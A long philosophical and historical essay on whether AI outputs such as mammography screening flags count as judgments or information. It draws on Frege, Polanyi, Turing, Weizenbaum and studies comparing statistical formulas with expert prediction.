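# Do AI systems make judgments, or only process information? What the answer means for relying on them

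## What judging is, and what a machine's output can be

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems score medical scans, rank job applicants, grade essays and approve or refuse loans, and people often call the results judgments. Whether that word fits has been disputed since the first electronic computers. One side holds that a machine's output is only information, like the number on a thermometer, and that judging starts when a person uses it. Others reply that some machines do judge, or that the question stops mattering once a machine is accurate enough. The answer affects how much weight a doctor or an official should give to an output, and who is responsible when it is wrong.

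In the German breast cancer screening program, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). If either finds something suspicious, they meet a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on software that adds a feature called a safety net to this process. The radiologist first reads the images without help. If she finds nothing but the software has classed the images as highly suspicious, it shows an alert, marks a region of the image, and prompts her to review her decision and accept or reject the suggestion.

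Suppose a radiologist finds nothing on a woman's scan, but an AI system flags a small pale patch. The radiologist must decide whether the woman should come back. The flag could be an opinion, a measurement, a piece of advice or just a question, and each would call for a different response.

### What "judged" can mean

In the thinnest sense, to judge something is to sort, score or rank it, and the result is an *evaluation*. The flag is clearly an evaluation, since the software scored the images and classed them as suspicious. There is little dispute about this sense of judging, because a coin-sorting machine does it too.

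*Judgment* requires more. To judge is to take something to be true, or to be the thing to do, for reasons that others can ask for. When the radiologist says that the patch is a tumor, a colleague can ask why, and "its edge is irregular" is a suitable answer. Some writers include more in the definition. In *Good news for humans* (London Business School), management professor Andrew Likierman defines judgement as relevant knowledge and experience combined with personal qualities to make decisions and form opinions. That definition almost rules out machines, because personal qualities belong to persons. Parsons (2026), in *Judging How to Think with AI*, stays closer to the plainer sense and ties judgment to commitments that a person can account for and revise. A radiologist who learns that the patch was a fold of skin, for example, has to take back the claim that it was a tumor.

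A *verdict* is a judgment that someone makes in a role that carries authority, such as judge, doctor or official, and must answer for. Variance Explained's *Heavy is the Head*, a newsletter essay on AI at work, traces "judgment" to the Latin *iudex*, a judge, and cites the Roman rule that a judge who gave an improper, biased or corrupt verdict had made the case his own and had to repay the person it affected. The decision to recall the woman or send her home is a verdict in this sense, because it comes from people whose role gives them the authority to make it, and she can demand an explanation from them.

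So "the AI judged the scan" is true if it means that the software evaluated the scan. It is open to dispute if it means that the software took the patch to be a tumor, for reasons. It is open to dispute on other grounds if it means that the software issued a verdict, because then someone has to explain how a program could answer for anything. (If no person answers either, philosophers speak of a "responsibility gap".)

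The complaint that AI "lacks judgment" is ambiguous in the same way. Variance Explained distinguishes three meanings: that AI lacks context, does not reason as a human brain does, and bears no accountability. Lack of context leads to poor evaluations, even from an excellent human judge. The complaint about reasoning concerns judgment, and the one about accountability concerns verdicts. Showing that one of these complaints is true does not show that the others are.

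### Frege on taking a thought to be true

The German logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between thinking and judging best explains why judgment is more than sorting. In *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought", 1918), he describes a *thought* as anything for which the question of truth can arise, roughly the content of a statement. He separates thinking, which is grasping a thought, from judging, which is acknowledging that the thought is true, and from asserting, which is making the judgment known to others.

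A yes/no question such as "Is there a tumor in the left breast?" contains the same thought as the statement "There is a tumor in the left breast." Whoever asks the question has already grasped that thought without yet judging it to be true. As Frege wrote in 1897, in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, "We can think without making a judgement." He believed that science usually advances in this order, with someone framing a thought as a question, investigating it, and only then recognizing it as true. A careful reading of a mammogram can follow the same order.

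The wording of a sentence does not settle whether it expresses a judgment. An actor on stage speaks sentences that look like assertions, but he asserts nothing, so he isn't lying when he speaks a line he knows to be false. Adding the word "true" does not help, since the actor can say that too. Likewise, if the alert on the screen read "suspicious region, left breast", the words would express a thought, but they would not settle whether anything had acknowledged that thought as true.

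Two descriptions of the safety net therefore fit equally well. The alert may work as a yes/no question, which presents the thought that there is a tumor and leaves it entirely to the radiologist to accept or reject it. Or the software may already have judged that there is a tumor, and the radiologist is deciding whether to agree. The images, the score and the marked region are the same in both cases.

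Frege's writings do not decide between these descriptions. He compared the dance of atoms in his own brain to an eddy in a river, and held that both are simply processes, neither true nor false. A description of physical processes, in neurons or in circuits, does not yet include a judgment, so his comparison does not support the idea that a brain acknowledges truths while a chip merely runs.

*Frege on Judgement and the Judging Agent* (van der Schaar, 2018) separates two points of view on judging. An observer can report that John judges that snow is white, which treats his judging as an event in the world, a relation between a man and a thought. One can also consider judging from the position of the person doing it, and van der Schaar argues that Frege's logic needs this second notion. "The software judged that the patch is a tumor" is an observer's report, and the dispute is over whether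 the software does anything that would make it true. Philosophers of computing later tried to say what that would take. Brian Cantwell Smith used the word "reckoning" for calculation that is not committed to the world its symbols are about.

The word "acknowledge" suggests that one can only acknowledge what is true. The philosopher Mark Textor reads Frege this way, and on his reading a false judgment is impossible, since there is at most an attempt at one. Van der Schaar objects that Frege never speaks of a pseudo-judgment when someone takes a false thought to be true. Her reading fits ordinary usage, in which a radiologist who mistakes a fold of skin for a tumor has judged wrongly. On her reading, whether software makes errors doesn't settle whether it judges.

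Frege's account covers only part of the definition of judgment given above. He denied that commands express thoughts, because they are neither true nor false, so his account leaves out "recall her" and the definition has to add "the thing to do". He is more helpful on reasons. He observed that error and superstition have causes just as correct knowledge does, so explaining how someone came to hold a thought true can never replace proving it. A list of the pixels that raised the software's score explains what caused the score, but a colleague who asks the radiologist for her reasons wants to know what supports her conclusion.

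### Information, and four kinds of output

*Information* is a feature of one thing from which someone could learn about another, whether or not anyone does. The rings in a tree stump carry information about the tree's age even if nobody counts them. The pale patch carries information about the tissue, and so does the flag, as long as flags and tumors occur together more often than they would by chance.

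American device law uses the word "information" to describe such software. The federal rule, eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, covers programs that help to characterize lesions as suspicious. In the wording that CustomsMobile, a website on trade regulations, reprints under the same title, the device "provides information about the lesion(s) to the user", and the clinical user makes the decisions about diagnosis and care. The rule assigns these roles but leaves open whether the software judges, because a judgment is also information. If a colleague at the consensus conference says "I would recall her", the colleague is judging, and also giving the radiologist information about the images.

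Outputs also differ in what they do. One kind is a *reading*, which is a measured value. The mammogram is a reading because it records how much radiation passed through the tissue. The breast density figure that software computes from the mammogram is also a reading.

A *prediction* is an estimate of an unknown fact, which may be about the present, such as whether a woman has cancer now. *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection* explains that most mammography software calculates a continuous score for the likelihood of malignancy from features such as a lesion's margins and density. Someone has to choose the score above which the software will label an image suspicious, and that person is deciding how many false alarms to tolerate. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, an experiment with Swedish mammograms, the highest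 score in any of the four views of a woman's breasts counted as the score for the whole exam. The researchers took their threshold from an earlier study, which had set it so that the software would match the average radiologist's specificity, meaning the share of healthy women whom a reader correctly identifies as healthy.

A *recommendation* proposes an action. The safety net's prompt is one, since it suggests that the radiologist change her reading and send the case on.

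A *decision* is an act that takes effect. The consensus conference makes one when it recalls the woman, but an output can also take effect without anyone choosing it case by case. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study called ScreenTrustCAD, in which exams above a preset risk score went to the consensus conference even when no radiologist had picked them out, so more people looked at the images. Eisemann and colleagues imagined using software to reduce human review instead. If it tagged an exam as normal, that would become the final result, and no radiologist would read the images.

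The same score can thus serve as a prediction, a recommendation or a decision, depending on whether the clinic displays it, words it as a suggestion or connects it directly to the next step. Nobody could tell which role the score plays by inspecting the software alone.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar list of outputs, which the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give as predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. "Content" means new material such as text or images. It overlaps with the other kinds, because a sentence in a machine-written radiology report could hold a measurement, an estimate or a piece of advice. According to the summary in Privacy World's *The ReAIlity of What an AI System Is* (2025), decisions in the Commission's sense automate processes that people traditionally handled using their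 judgment. But a machine can take over such processes without judging anything, as an automatic barrier did when it replaced the attendant in a car park. People can also judge without making a decision. A radiologist who privately thinks the patch is harmless has made a judgment even if she hasn't typed anything yet.

### The two claims of the augmentation view

According to the *augmentation view*, people should treat machine outputs as information that extends their senses and reasoning, and should do the judging themselves. The view includes both a factual claim and a claim about how people should act.

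The factual claim is that machines do not judge. Likierman writes that whatever a machine does through AI, "it does not exercise judgement". IAPP's *When machines judge without knowing*, a trade article on cybersecurity, makes a similar claim about language models, the programs that produce text: "They generate outputs, not accountable decisions." The word "accountable" shifts the claim from judgments toward verdicts.

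The claim about conduct is that people should use the outputs as evidence and decide for themselves. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, recommend roughly this on behalf of the European Society of Breast Imaging. They regard AI as an optional aid whose findings the radiologist may accept or overrule in light of all the clinical information, without having to explain the choice in the report.

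Deferring to software may be sensible even if it judges nothing, just as it is sensible to trust a kitchen scale over one's own hand. Likierman, who denies machines any judgement, also cites the physician Eric Topol's account of AI as superior to humans in some medical specialties, including radiology. A clinic that accepted both points could consistently adopt the rule "recall every woman the software flags".

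One might object that a clinic that defers in this way is still treating the output as information, which it has weighed and found to outweigh everything else. The objection is partly right, so the claim about conduct must be stricter and say that a person should form a judgment about each woman, with the output as one piece of evidence among others. A radiologist who follows the clinic's rule does not do that. The clinic judged once, when it adopted the rule, and since then the device's output has determined the result in each case.

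Even if the software does judge, its users may have good reason to treat its output as evidence, because radiologists already treat one another's judgments this way. Both readers of a mammogram judge it, and the consensus conference weighs their findings. In the Swedish records behind *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, the original radiologists knew each woman's biopsy history and any symptom she had reported, while the software scored images. Someone who has seen only part of a file can still judge the case, but a sensible colleague would ask what the rest of the file contained.

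For the same reason, the advice to treat outputs as information does not show that machines don't judge, because the advice can have other grounds. Schiaffino and colleagues base theirs on a lack of evidence that AI improves long-term clinical outcomes. If that evidence arrived, their reason would disappear, whatever the software was doing inside. Another reason, from Variance Explained, is that people would want a person to answer for it when a driverless car killed somebody, even if such cars were far safer than human drivers, and that wish makes sense whether or not the car judges.

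An argument needs a further premise to get from the claim of fact to the claim about conduct. That premise might be that only something that judges deserves deference, or that whatever settles a case must be able to give reasons for the result. Someone who rejects both premises can say that the software has judged nothing and still follow its flag.

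## The computer as a tool of the senses and the mind, 1949–1976

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi supplied a premise that would connect the two claims. He held that a machine's result is not a conclusion until a person accepts it as one. If he was right, nobody is judging the individual cases when the clinic recalls every woman the software flags, not even the software.

### Gödel and Kant in Manchester

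Polanyi put his case to some of the first computer scientists on 27 October 1949, at a discussion on the mind and the computing machine held by the University of Manchester's philosophy department. The philosopher Dorothy Emmet organized the discussion, and the mathematicians Alan Turing and Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson attended. Somebody in the department took rough notes, which survive as Turing and others' *The Mind and the Computing Machine*. Polanyi had also prepared a written statement, which Blum (2010) published in *Michael Polanyi* with a few comments that someone else, possibly Turing, had written on it.

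The statement opens with a theorem by Kurt Gödel about formal systems. A *formal system* is a fixed list of axioms with exact rules for deriving further formulas, and Polanyi assumed that a computer can do just what such a system can. Gödel had shown that if such a system is consistent and covers arithmetic, there are formulas it can neither prove nor disprove. One of them amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system." Lucas, in his 1959 talk *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, explains why a person can still see that this formula is true. If it were false, the system could prove it and would have proved a falsehood, which a sound system cannot do. So the formula is true, and therefore unprovable. Polanyi concluded that the mind does something here that no machine can.

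Newman replied that the extra formulas follow from a definite rule, so a machine could produce them too. Polanyi had written that our minds are not limited as formal languages are, and a note in the other handwriting reads, "But they are. Otherwise we get into the paradoxes." Turing answered at more length in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), which Hodges, in *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, links to the Manchester conversations. He granted that every particular machine has limits but pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect free of them. He also argued that finding a question one machine gets wrong shows only that machine's limits, since another might answer it correctly.

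The reasoning also works only if the system is consistent, because contradictory axioms prove every formula, including the one that was supposed to be unprovable. A person may have no way to tell whether a complicated system is consistent. I would not rely much on Gödel here, and the augmentation view doesn't need to either, since a radiologist can judge a scan without outdoing any formal system.

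Polanyi also used an argument from Kant, which is closer to the radiologist's problem. Someone has to decide when a rule applies, and if a second rule governs that decision, someone has to apply the second rule too. Kant called the talent that stops this regress "judgment" and said that people can practice it but nobody can teach it. Polanyi gave the example of legal reformers in France and Switzerland, who had tried to bind judges to a strict application of the codes but failed because a body of interpretation grew up around the codes anyway.

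He inferred from this that no machine could have the talent, since nobody can teach it. This assumes that a machine can gain an ability only if someone states the rules for it. But Turing proposed another way in 1950, which was to build a simple "child machine" and educate it. Developers of mammography software do something similar when they train a program on thousands of scans without writing down what a tumor looks like.

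### Accrediting a result

Polanyi had a better argument, which appears in the Manchester notes only as a remark about the "semantic function". He published it in a three-page comment, "The Hypothesis of Cybernetics" (1951–52). Mullins's *Notes on Polanyi's 1954 Lecture "Rules of Rightness"* (2023) traces that comment back to the 1949 statement. Polanyi set out the argument more fully in *Rules of Rightness*, a lecture he gave in Chicago in 1954.

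Polanyi says that a formal system depends on a person at several points. Someone has to recognize a mark as the same symbol each time it appears and know how to use it, take a row of symbols as asserting something, and finally be convinced that whatever satisfies the axioms also satisfies the theorem. He calls "proof" a success-word, a term he borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. He means that moving symbols around by rule is not proof until it has convinced someone. To *accredit* a result, in this sense, is to accept it as showing what it is supposed to show. This is close to what Frege meant by acknowledging a thought as true, though Polanyi stresses that the person commits herself and may be wrong.

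Programmers can automate some of this, for example by writing a program that checks proofs, but then somebody has to accept the checker. Polanyi thought it nonsensical to try to remove the last informal step. He compared the attempt to a Hungarian transport minister's order to detach the last carriage from every train because the last carriage swayed.

Since a computer is a formal system in hardware, Polanyi concluded that it functions only in combination with a mind and the things the mind uses it to refer to. The machine cannot properly be said to calculate without a person, though a person can calculate without it. Suppose the mammography software displays a score of 87 in an empty room. The score carries information about the woman, but on Polanyi's account nobody has yet inferred anything about her.

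This seems right about computers that people use as tools, but it does not show that no machine could do the accrediting. To show that, Polanyi needed a further premise, that accepting a result cannot itself be a mechanical process. He defended it by arguing that nobody can fully specify a mind as one can a machine. Turing had already attacked this argument in Manchester, saying that the mind is "only said to be unspecifiable because it has not yet been ..." and that people could not work out the program inside even quite a simple machine. In 1950 he gave the example of a small program he had written for the Manchester computer, which answered any sixteen-digit number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one. Our inability to find the rules behind a radiologist's skill is therefore poor evidence that there are none.

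The philosopher Wolfe Mays, who was at the discussion, objected much later that Turing had confused the mind with the brain. In the remark that Blum quotes, Polanyi calls only the mind unspecifiable. Defending Polanyi this way means accepting the conclusion of his own statement, that if the brain works as a machine, it does not determine the mind. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has to give up some other part of his case.

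### Consciousness and courtesy

Emmet told the meeting that the vital difference seemed to be that a machine is not conscious. Jefferson had taken a similar position in a public lecture that June, saying he would accept that a machine equals a brain only when it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew it had done so.

Turing replied in 1950 that Jefferson's standard, applied strictly, would rule out other people as well. One could be certain that a machine thinks only by being that machine and feeling oneself thinking, and the same is true of a person. Instead of arguing about this, we usually follow what he called the polite convention that everyone thinks. He then imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet. The machine explains that "a spring day" would not scan in place of "a summer's day", and that "a winter's day" would scan but nobody wants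 to be compared to one. If the machine could keep this up, he thought, Jefferson would not dismiss it as an easy contrivance. Turing allowed that consciousness is mysterious, but he did not think the mystery had to be solved before one could answer whether machines can think.

Turing had dismissed as absurd the idea of settling whether machines can think by a Gallup poll of how people use "machine" and "think". Mays (1952), in *Can Machines Think?*, said he could not run such a survey and turned to the Oxford English Dictionary, where he found a machine contrasted with "a being having life, consciousness and will". That contrast makes the answer true by definition, but it leaves open whether a computer is a machine in the dictionary's sense.

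Polanyi was nearer to Turing here than he realized, because he too thought that people credit each other with minds without proof. When two persons meet as equals, Polanyi says, "each must credit the other with the powers he claims for himself". He saw nothing wrong with a doctor treating a patient's reflexes as a mechanism while recording them, but nobody can treat a colleague that way and still be talking to a colleague. Turing would have extended the same credit to a machine that stood up to questioning. In a footnote, Polanyi took the imitation game to be only about whether a machine could deceive people about its nature. That reading leaves out Turing's sonnet example, in which the examiner asks for reasons and follows them up.

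Turing's reply is about a machine that people could question, so it does not apply to the software that flagged the pale patch, which cannot take questions. In 1980 John Searle reopened the dispute over whether passing such an examination would be enough to show that a machine thinks.

### Attending through a tool

Besides accreditation, which concerns what happens when a result comes in, Polanyi's *Personal Knowledge* (1958) explains how a tool helps someone reach a result. A person driving in a nail watches the nail. She also feels the hammer's handle against her palm, but she uses that feeling to guide the blow and doesn't dwell on it. Polanyi calls her awareness of the feeling in her palm *subsidiary* and her awareness of the nail *focal*. Gulick's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* describes this as a "from-to" structure, since she attends from the feeling to the nail. Similarly, a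 blind man who is new to his stick feels knocks against his hand, but after some practice he feels the curb.

Polanyi gives the example of a medical student learning to read chest X-rays. At first the student sees ribs, the heart and some spidery blotches, and cannot see what the radiologist is describing. Over some weeks the student stops noticing the ribs and begins to see the lungs, with their scars and signs of disease. By then the student is looking from the film to the lungs it shows. Polanyi counted this skill as *connoisseurship*, which explicit rules can never fully capture.

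He did not limit this to the senses. Beira (2026), in *Michael Polanyi and Technology*, quotes a line from *Personal Knowledge*: "Natural science is an expansion of observing; technology, of contriving; mathematics, of understanding." A computer that does mathematics could then extend the mind much as a stick extends the hand. With accreditation added, this yields an argument for the augmentation view, although the arrangement in steps is not Polanyi's:

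1. A person who uses a tool well attends from the tool to something beyond it.
2. What she meets there becomes a finding only when she accepts it as true.
3. A computer is a tool of this kind, because its symbols refer to things only through the people who rely on it.
4. So a computer's output is not a judgment about a case. It is something from which a person can attend to the case.
5. If she lets the output settle the case, she stops attending to the case, and nobody judges it.
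6. Where a case calls for judgment, then, she should use the output to examine the case and judge it herself.

A critic could ask why a case should call for judgment at all if following the computer's output gives better results. The answer depends on what the results are. But the comparison of a computer's output to a stick has a more basic problem, and one can test the comparison without knowing how accurate the computer is.

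### Hacking's microscope

Ian Hacking's "Do We See Through a Microscope?" (1981) answers philosophers who thought that we only infer things from a microscope's image and don't see them through it. Hacking pointed out that people learn to see with a microscope by doing things, not just by looking, as when a biologist pushes a fine needle into a cell and watches it go in. He also described tiny metal grids with labeled squares, which technicians make by drawing the grid large, shrinking it photographically and depositing metal along the lines. The same grid and labels appear under microscopes that work on quite different physical principles. It would be an absurd coincidence if all these instruments produced the same false pattern.

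Hacking concluded that we see with a microscope when its image is a good map, meaning that the parts of the image stand in the same relations as the parts of the specimen. In his view, we can still see this way when a computer processes the data in between. His example was a pilot flying very low, whose computer-processed display stretches heights and compresses distances. He had no doubt that the pilot sees the terrain.

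An enhanced mammogram passes this test. Software has raised the contrast, but a patch in the image still shows where the tissue is. The radiologist can follow the patch's edge, compare the other breast and ask for another view.

A bare "cancer: yes" does not pass. The word "yes" has no parts that could correspond to the edge of the patch or its density, so she learns nothing more by looking harder at it. She can believe it, disbelieve it, or go back to the scan. The connoisseurship that the student spent weeks acquiring has gone into producing the label, which gives her no way to use her own.

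A comparison in Polanyi's 1954 lecture applies here, though he used it for another purpose. A map of the 200 largest English towns lets a reader see some 20,000 routes between pairs of them at a glance. A list of the towns' latitudes and longitudes contains the same information, as 400 numbers, but is nearly useless for finding one's way. Polanyi says a computer could work out a route from the list, but a person could not simply read it off. The enhanced image is like the map because a viewer can read many things from it, while "Cancer: yes" gives only one conclusion, like an instruction to turn left.

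A heat map, a colored overlay showing which parts of the scan contributed most to the software's score, is harder to classify. It directs the radiologist to a spot she can then examine herself, much as a colleague might by pointing. But the colors show how the software responded to the scan. Red does not stand for dense tissue or anything else in the breast, and a fold of skin that wrongly raised the score could appear as bright as a tumor. She would be mistaken to read the colors the way she reads the gray levels underneath.

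A thermometer also gives a single value, and it is still an instrument. I think it differs from the classifier because its user can move it, put it in ice water and watch the number change, just as the blind man taps again a few inches to the left. A classifier that rescored the scan as the radiologist covered different regions would be a little more like the blind man's stick, though she would be learning as much about the program as about the breast.

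So the third step of the argument holds for some outputs but not others, and the screen design may matter more than the algorithm. When the screen shows only a label, the radiologist still has to accept or reject it, but she is then deciding whether to adopt a conclusion. What justifies her trust in an opaque source of conclusions is a separate question from how she sees through a lens.

### Licklider's division of labor

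The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had a more practical reason for keeping people in charge. While preparing "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), he tracked his working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how noise affects the intelligibility of speech. After hours of calculating and plotting to make the results comparable, he saw the answer in a few seconds.

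He proposed that people set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, which meant judging what the results were worth and not just scoring them. Computers would do the time-consuming routine work in between. They could also make elementary evaluations where the statistics allowed, and even some diagnoses, but in a secondary role.

Polanyi and even Turing give some support to leaving goals and hypotheses to people. Polanyi (1966) says in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* that no rules can account for how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry. In a 1939 paper that Blum discusses, Turing set aside "that most important faculty which distinguishes topics of interest from others" and treated the mathematician as someone who only determines whether propositions are true. Similarly, a mammography program starts with a question that people have already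 chosen.

Licklider, however, saw the computer as a partner. His model was the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, two different organisms that need each other, and he contrasted this with older systems in which mechanical parts merely extended the operator's arm or eye. He did not claim that machines cannot judge, and considered it quite possible that they would eventually outdo the brain in most of what it does. He thought the partnership might last ten years or five hundred. He divided the work according to what each partner is good at, so the division has to change when their abilities do. The accreditation argument, if it works at all, would still hold as machines improve.

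### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted a limit on computers that would still hold as they improved. In the mid-1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations by searching the user's sentences for keywords and rearranging the words by fixed rules. Its best-known version played the kind of psychotherapist who mostly repeats the patient's remarks as questions, so it needed no knowledge of the world. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recounts that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, began a conversation with it and soon asked him to leave the room.

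This complicates Polanyi's view. He was right that the meaning came from the person at the keyboard, but she supplied it without effort and apparently without deciding to. A person's acceptance of an output therefore does not show that anyone has examined it.

Weizenbaum was more alarmed by the psychiatrists. In 1966, Kenneth Colby and his colleagues suggested that a computer system might one day handle several hundred patients an hour. They added that it would not replace human therapists but would make them much more efficient. Everyone involved could have called this augmentation, even though no therapist would be listening to most of the patients.

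Weizenbaum's book separates deciding from choosing. A program decides when it follows a branch that its rules lay down. The reason it took that branch can be traced to an earlier one, and so on back to an instruction that somebody gave it. Terry Winograd's program for moving simulated blocks could answer a series of questions about why it had done something, and its last answer was "because you asked me to". Weizenbaum thought that a human act may also involve a chain of calculations, but that the explanation ends with "because I chose to". He recognized that people can also decide without choosing, and said this of workers who make decisions all day and never seem to make a choice. In his sense, a radiologist who recalls every patient the software flags because the clinic told her to would be deciding, not choosing.

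It describes well what it means to take responsibility for an act, but it is a weak proof that computers cannot choose, because a person's choice may well have come in part from parents and teachers.

Weizenbaum's main conclusion does not need that proof. He was willing to grant that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, sometimes even correct ones, but he argued that people ought not to give them such tasks. His two reasons do not fit together very well. The first is that nobody *now* knows how to make a computer wise, which allows that somebody might find out. The second is meant to hold forever, since it says that a computer would always reach its results on grounds that no human being should accept. He never explained clearly enough what is wrong with those grounds.

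John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence and ran the Stanford laboratory, attacked Weizenbaum's book in a review called "An Unreasonable Book" (1976). He found it "moralistic and incoherent". He was frightened by its suggestion that some research is "obscene" and that scientists should not do it, because officials could use such a vague word to forbid whatever they disliked. Weizenbaum reports that McCarthy once asked him what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and that McCarthy's own answer was "nothing".

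That may be true as a claim about knowledge, but it wouldn't settle who should be the judge, since a convicted man may also want someone who can be held accountable for the sentence. McCarthy's complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. Weizenbaum would keep computers out of any function that involves interpersonal respect, understanding and love. This rule surely covers telling a woman that she has cancer, and surely doesn't cover measuring the density of her breast tissue. Reading the scan lies somewhere between the two, and it is unclear whether the rule covers it.

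## Statistical prediction and expert judgment since 1954

By the time Weizenbaum and McCarthy quarreled, psychologists had spent decades comparing the accuracy of experts with that of formulas simple enough to work out by hand, and the formulas had usually been at least as accurate. This is a problem for the augmentation view, which gives the expert the final decision. If she is wrong more often than the formula, it is hard to see why she should have it. The philosophers Bishop and Trout argue that experts would sometimes do better to hand their cases to a formula that a smart eight-year-old could solve, and then "submit to the child's will".

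### Formulas against experts

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men and women paroled from Illinois prisons. For each parolee, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and type of crime, were favorable. Two prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. Their predictions of success on parole were right 85 and 80 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the count. Their predictions of failure were right only 30 and 51 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the count. The psychiatrists could leave doubtful cases undecided, while the count produced a forecast for everyone.

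In his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected comparisons of two ways to make predictions. In clinical prediction, a person thinks the evidence over and reaches a conclusion. In statistical (or "mechanical") prediction, a fixed procedure combines the evidence, so anyone who follows it gets the same answer. Both methods can use the same evidence, and a formula may even include a clinician's impression of the patient.

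Meehl concluded that the formula did about as well as the clinician or better in all but one of 16 to 20 studies, depending on which studies are counted (reproduced in Pollock, *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*). Grove and Meehl (1996) later wrote in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the exception rested on inflated statistics and should have counted as a tie. In 1954 Meehl was cautious about how widely the result applied, since nearly all the studies concerned predictions of success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and they gave few details about how skilled the clinicians were.

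The clinicians often had more information than the formula used. In one study Meehl reviewed, a clerk predicted the grades of 162 college freshmen with an equation that used their high school rank and one test score. Counselors predicted the same grades from those two numbers plus further tests, an eight-page form and an interview. The predictions can be scored by their correlation with the actual grades, where 0 means they are no guide and 1 means they match perfectly. For women, the two methods did about equally well, at 0.70 for the clerk and 0.69 for the counselors. For men, the clerk did better, at 0.45 against 0.35.

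The study compared the clerk's predictions with the counselors' and showed that the counselors' thinking had not made theirs any better. This does not make the clerk the better judge of students, because he may not have thought about them at all.

The largest review is Grove, Zald and colleagues' *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), which covers 136 studies of human health and behavior. Mechanical predictions were on average about 10 percent more accurate than clinical ones, and substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. In Grove and Meehl's earlier summary of the same studies, the formula was more accurate in 64, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly tied in 64. Grove and Meehl counted a result as a tie if the gap was smaller than the difference between 50 and 60 percent correct. Aegisdottir (2006) reviewed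 67 studies and found a similar advantage for statistical methods, 13 percent in the most stringent sample.

Experts predicted about as well as the formulas in about half the studies, so "formulas beat experts" overstates the result a little. Grove and Meehl thought it fair to count ties in the formula's favor because it costs less. That makes sense for a clinic with a budget, but a tie gives no reason to think the expert's predictions are worse. Experts should be more troubled that the eight studies in which they did better had nothing obvious in common. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where clinicians do better, and found none. Training and experience also made little difference.

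The review also excluded some studies in which clinicians could decline to make a prediction. This was reasonable, because clinicians could have skipped hard cases that the formula had to predict. But a careful judge should sometimes say that the evidence is insufficient, and a comparison under these rules doesn't credit clinicians for doing so.

### Why a model of the judge beats the judge

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tried to improve on experts by modeling their own judgments. In data that Meehl had collected, 29 clinical psychologists had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only eleven scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weighted sum of the eleven scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He used the patients' actual diagnoses only to test these models, and 25 of the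 29 were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on. When he built the models from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, 72 percent still did better than the psychologist.

The margin was small. The models' average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31, and the psychologists' was 0.28. Goldberg's figures show where the difference comes from. The best possible weighted sum of the eleven scores correlated 0.46 with the diagnoses. The model of a typical psychologist, also a weighted sum, correlated 0.68 with that best sum, so its correlation with the diagnoses was 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31.

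The psychologist does not always follow her weights. Some days she is tired, and sometimes she sees a pattern that no weighted sum can express. Her ratings correlated only 0.77 with those of her model, which reduces the model's 0.31 to about 0.24. Some of her departures from the model tracked something real about the patients, which adds back between 0.04 and 0.05 and brings her to 0.28. Her inconsistency lowered her accuracy more than her extra insight raised it.

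Averaging several people's judgments also reduces inconsistency, because one psychologist's occasional lapses mostly cancel out. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings reached 0.35, and modeling that average did not improve the result. However, few clinics can afford 29 opinions on every patient.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) describes how he and Bernard Corrigan tested whether the psychologists' weights mattered much. They first put the items on a common scale and kept only the direction of each one, meaning whether a higher score was a good or a bad sign. They then drew the weights at random, 10,000 times for each task, and also tried giving every item the same weight. The table gives the average correlation with the outcome for four of their tasks.

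| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights or better, and equal weights did better still. (The 0.19 in the last row is weak evidence because it comes from only 23 students.) Dawes concluded that the trick is to know "what variables to look at and then know how to add".

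He knew of one published exception. Forty-three bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and on average they classified 74 percent correctly, against 72 percent for models of their judgments. After Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios, 72 percent of the models beat the officers they were based on. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80 percent of the firms correctly.

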